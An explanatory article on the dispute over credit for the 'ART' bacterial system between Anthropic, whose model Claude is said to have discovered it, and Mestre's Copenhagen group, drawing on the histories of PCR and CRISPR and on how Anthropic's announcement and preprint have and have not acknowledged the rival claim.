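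Anthropic's claim to the partner gene is a little less secure than its claim to the array. Sharifi and Ye's software also lists the genes around each RT. Biologists have been producing such lists for years, and one may well include the partner gene. Only a published observation that the gene repeatedly appears beside this RT would weaken Anthropic's claim much.

The two sides actually disagree about the array, and Anthropic has worded its claim badly. Private records could disprove that it was "the first to notice", a risk it would have avoided by writing "the first to describe". If Mestre produces a reliable record from 2025, the company will keep its priority for having published but will have to withdraw "the first to notice".

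Some credit for the RNA belongs to the researchers who infected *Staphylococcus* with the phage and made their measurements public. Anthropic was the first to say publicly what those measurements meant, and it then added evidence from its own laboratory experiments. The phrase "related molecules" is too vague to outweigh that.

Names matter less than they might seem to. Zoologists have a formal rule that gives priority to the oldest valid name for a species, but no such rule is enforced for systems like ART, so biologists settle on a name by using it. Francisco Mojica in Spain had his own name for the CRISPR repeats until he and Ruud Jansen in the Netherlands agreed on the present one, which Jansen's team published in 2002. "ART" has the advantage of being in the preprint, but biologists could still adopt "jumbotron" if a Copenhagen paper explained what the system does.

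Function probably matters more than all the other rows together. Anthropic introduced ART with the story of Taq polymerase, a heat-resistant enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, which became the basis of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. The Nobel Prize for PCR went to Kary Mullis, who invented the method, not to anyone who found the bacterium or the enzyme. CRISPR has a similar history. Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Japan reported the odd DNA repeats in 1987, and a team at the food company Danisco first showed by experiment in 2007 that they protect bacteria from phages. Few people outside the field have heard of Ishino. Whoever shows what ART does for the phage will probably get most of the credit for it, and both sides can still try.

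Mestre's supporters can still make a good case on the array. On his account, his team already knew about the repeats and was presumably trying to explain them before publishing. A company with far more money then announced the part of the work that takes the least time. He had also put his analyses into that company's product. This makes Anthropic a bit more like a journal reviewer than an ordinary competitor would be, since reviewers see unpublished work in confidence and must not use it. If his files did reach the model, the discovery would not have been independent. Publishing first would then not entitle Anthropic to sole credit, and biologists would expect it to share authorship or at least say where the idea came from.

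The comparison with a reviewer only works if something passed from his account to the search, and nobody has shown that it did.

Anthropic can answer that it did what the rule asks by releasing the evidence so that anyone can check it. Mestre's team could have posted a two-page preprint for free at any time after noticing the repeats, and didn't. Perhaps it had good reasons, but a biologist in another laboratory who wanted to study these RNAs in the summer of 2026 would have found no account of them to start from. Anthropic has the stronger argument on disclosure, whatever anyone's motives were, but that argument doesn't settle who saw the array first.

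### Has Anthropic acknowledged Mestre's claim?

Anthropic does not appear to have acknowledged the Copenhagen work in anything it has published about ART, though it has had several chances to do so since Mestre's objection appeared on 27 September.

Anthropic modified the announcement on 7 October and again on 28 October. The headline and opening paragraph are the same in both versions. In them, Anthropic still says that Claude "discovered a novel enzyme system" with only high-level direction from its scientists, and does not mention Mestre. Some of the edits were cosmetic. By 28 October, Anthropic had moved the page from the news section of its website to the research section, divided it into three chapters and added a link to an article from 20 October. The date of the last modification is therefore not evidence that the company changed its account of who found what.

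The claim that Claude was the first to notice the array also seems to have persisted through the first weeks of the dispute, since Recul still attributed it to Anthropic on 16 October. According to the same article, the company did not respond when CNN emailed it for comment.

The bioRxiv version gave the company another opportunity to acknowledge Mestre's claim. Its identifier contains the date 5 October, which suggests that Yoon and colleagues submitted it eight days after the New York Times published his account. Recul links to the preprint and describes his claim in the same article, but does not report that the preprint cites him or addresses the claim. Nobody has confirmed this from the full reference list. A citation of Mestre's surveys from 2020 or 2022 would be routine in any paper on bacterial RTs, and would not acknowledge his claim unless the preprint also mentioned his unpublished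 work on jumbotrons.

A standard way to acknowledge another group's unpublished finding is to write that the group reports having made the same observation and to mark this as a personal communication. This commits the authors to very little, since they only report what the other group told them. Anthropic could add such a sentence in a revised preprint, and bioRxiv keeps every version public with its date.
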